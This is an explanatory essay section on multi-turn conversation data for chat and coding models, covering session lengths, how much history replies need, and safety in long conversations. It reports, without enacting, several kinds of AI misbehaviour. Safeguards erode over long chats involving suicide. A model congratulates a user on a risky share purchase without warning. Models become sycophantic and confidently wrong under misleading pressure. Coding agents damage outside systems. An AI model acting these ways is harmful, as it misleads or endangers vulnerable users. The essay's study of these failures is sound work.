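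Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, gathered 20,574 coding sessions from developers who had published their logs. Sessions with command-line agents had a median of five user messages and a 95th percentile of 59. For agents built into a code editor, the figures were three and 25. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had opted into logging, with roughly 13 prompts and 110 tool calls per session. The median turn with Claude Code took about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand took 55 minutes or more. The samples overlap because Tang, Chen and colleagues included sessions from SWE-chat.

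A session with only one user message may still be a multi-turn exchange for training purposes. In Lv and colleagues' data, such sessions averaged almost ten tool calls, and the model had to take each result into account.

Lv and colleagues also report that the training corpus for their deployed assistant was entirely single-turn, which did not match how people used it. A similar mismatch appeared with Claude 4, which had trouble in agent tests after safety training on ordinary chat. Lv and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on about 6,300 simulated sessions, nearly all multi-turn, and the overall score on their own benchmark rose by 4% for one model and 16% for the other.

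Users corrected the agent in 39% of the multi-turn sessions. Lv and colleagues used keywords to sort corrections by type, and about 58% of those they sorted were about lost context, which can happen only when there is earlier conversation. But Tang and colleagues, who had a model read whole sessions and checked a sample by hand, attributed only 4% of breakdowns to lost context. Their largest category was failure to follow a clear instruction, which single-turn examples can in principle teach a model to avoid. The two estimates differ too much to establish how often conversation length itself causes failures.

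### How much of the history a good answer needs

A long conversation may still be a series of short exchanges that depend little on each other. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deleting parts of the history from real chats and having models write the next reply. The test used 350 conversations of five to ten rounds, taken from WildChat and a second collection, ShareLM. It covered four models, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-5.2. A judge model compared each reply with one written from the full history.

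| What the model saw besides the new message | Comparable quality | Comparable focus on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages without the replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a loose standard here because it allows a gap of up to ten percentage points between the confidence intervals of the two win rates. Still, models usually answered about as well with an eighth of the text, partly because 36.4% of later user messages could stand alone. For example, someone who has asked for an imaginary Christopher Nolan film might next ask for an imaginary Wes Anderson one.

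This weakens the case for multi-turn data in ordinary use. If the 36.4% held for all chats, only about a quarter of user messages in the later WildChat release would depend on anything earlier, and about half in ShareChat. Many of those would need only the previous exchange. This fits Graf and colleagues' experiment, where two-turn data did about as well as eight-turn data. But deleting all of the earlier conversation made replies clearly worse, so the result supports short conversations more than single exchanges.

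One finding supports the opposite conclusion. In about 14% of GPT-5.2's replies, the judge found something wrongly carried over from an earlier reply, such as an invented fact or a setting from old code. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. They conclude that the content of the replies caused the problem, not their length. The test is a little too easy, since unrelated text leaves nothing to carry over. Still, single-turn training includes no examples in which a model has to question its own earlier replies.

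The study has little bearing on safety. The researchers removed toxic chats and selected the rest by keywords for topics such as coding, homework and business. The judge rated quality and focus, but not whether something the user had said earlier should have changed the answer. In the conversation about the employer's shares, the last exchange includes the worried spouse and the plan to invest the other half, but not the model's congratulations in round three, which came without a warning. A model that saw only that exchange could still write a reply that reads well and stays on topic.

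### When the rare conversations are the dangerous ones

Some safety failures do more harm than others, and some of the worst known ones happened in long conversations. This makes matching the data to typical use harder to justify than it would be if all mistakes were about equally harmful.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. The company didn't define "long" or say how often this happened.

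Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company described a new test made of long, difficult conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail them. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. It also reported that only about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, that is about a million people a week.

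The next update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), reports that OpenAI trained the model to interpret a request in light of earlier warning signs, because a message that looks ordinary on its own can mean something different after such signs. OpenAI also added "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

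OpenAI doesn't give the scores behind those percentages. If the 50% is a relative increase in safe responses, the model passed at most two thirds of the suicide and self-harm tests before the update. Those tests must then be harder than the ones behind the 95% figure, so that figure doesn't show that the problem was nearly solved in 2025. All of these tests are OpenAI's own. The summaries are a separate part of the product, so better training data was only part of the remedy.

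#### Is length itself the problem?

OpenAI's wording suggests that models get worse as conversations get longer. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) checked this in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, using 999 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a test of factual knowledge. They asked each question either immediately or at the end of a scripted conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. The earlier turns were procedural small talk, discussion of the same subject, vague talk about invented things, or attempts to push the model towards the wrong answer.

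Across 12 combinations of three small open models and four kinds of conversation, accuracy rose with length in eight, showed no clear trend in three and fell in one. In small talk, which comes closest to testing length alone, all three models became more accurate as the conversation went on.

The exception was Qwen2.5 under misleading pressure. As the conversation grew, it gave fewer right answers and fewer "I don't know" responses. The loss of accuracy was modest, with the odds of a right answer over a wrong one falling by at most about a quarter between one turn and 21. But Neergaard and colleagues worried that the loss came with growing confidence, which makes errors harder for a user to catch.

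The result doesn't apply directly to current commercial models or to people in distress, but it is consistent with the sycophancy tests, in which sustained argument had a large effect on most models. A conversation's content seems to matter more than its length, so padding training examples with pleasant small talk would probably do little to improve safety.

The researchers treated 16 turns as an average conversation, citing *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023), a study of chats that people shared online. That study counts each message as a turn, so 16 turns are eight rounds. The average can also mislead because conversation lengths varied so widely. Almost two thirds of the conversations finished within ten messages, while a few had more than 700.

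#### A worked example

Long conversations can account for most of the harm even if they are rare and only moderately riskier. Suppose 5% of a service's conversations last more than ten turns, with an average of 20, while the rest average two. Suppose also that each turn of a long conversation is four times as likely to produce a harmful reply as a turn of a short one. The long conversations would then produce about two thirds of the harmful replies. These numbers are hypothetical, although 5% is close to the 3.7% in the first WildChat release.

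| | Up to ten turns | More than ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Turns | 1.9 million | 1 million |
| Harmful replies per million turns | 10 | 40 |
| Expected harmful replies | 19 | 40 |

Long conversations make up 5% of all conversations but produce 68% of the harmful replies. They contain so many turns that they would produce 34% even if every turn carried the same risk. They would produce more than half once their risk per turn reached 1.9 times that of shorter conversations. A team that sampled training examples in proportion to conversations would draw 5% of them from long conversations, where most of the harmful replies occur.

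The answer depends heavily on the risk per turn, and nobody has published that figure by conversation length. The closest real figures show a lower rate of problems in longer sessions. Tang and colleagues found 0.05 visible breakdowns per user turn in command-line sessions and 0.13 in the shorter editor sessions. If harmful replies followed that ratio, the long conversations in the example would account for only 17% of them. But those figures compare two kinds of product, with different agents and tasks, and nine in ten of the breakdowns led only to wasted effort or lost trust for the developer. When agents did damage something, the damage was more likely to affect the wider project or outside systems in command-line sessions.

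Some conversations may also be long because they are risky, since someone in distress or determined to get a dangerous answer has more reason to keep typing. Cutting such a conversation short wouldn't remove the danger, and the model would still need to behave well in it.

### What the logs leave out

A log of one exchange looks the same whether the user got what they wanted or gave up. Huang and colleagues found WildChat users who abandoned a failing conversation and started a new one, so one long attempt was recorded as two shorter conversations. Conversely, some of the 700-message chats from 2023 are probably that long because the user never pressed "new chat" between topics.

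Baumann and colleagues estimate how much missing sessions could lower the average success score of their coding sessions. A judge model gave the recorded sessions an average of 73 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions had been abandoned without leaving a record, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 59. The 20% is an assumption, since the records don't show how many sessions are missing.

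Most business use is private. The customer-service sample and the logs behind *PersonaForge* show some of it, but each covers one organization's product. Tang and colleagues warn that their data overrepresents early adopters and underrepresents private projects and internal company use. Chat companies have the fullest records, but OpenAI's three posts give only counts of users and messages that show distress, not the conversation lengths required for the worked example.

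Transcripts also stop when the user leaves. A log of the conversation about the employer's shares would end with a friendly exchange and would not show the user's purchase the next morning.
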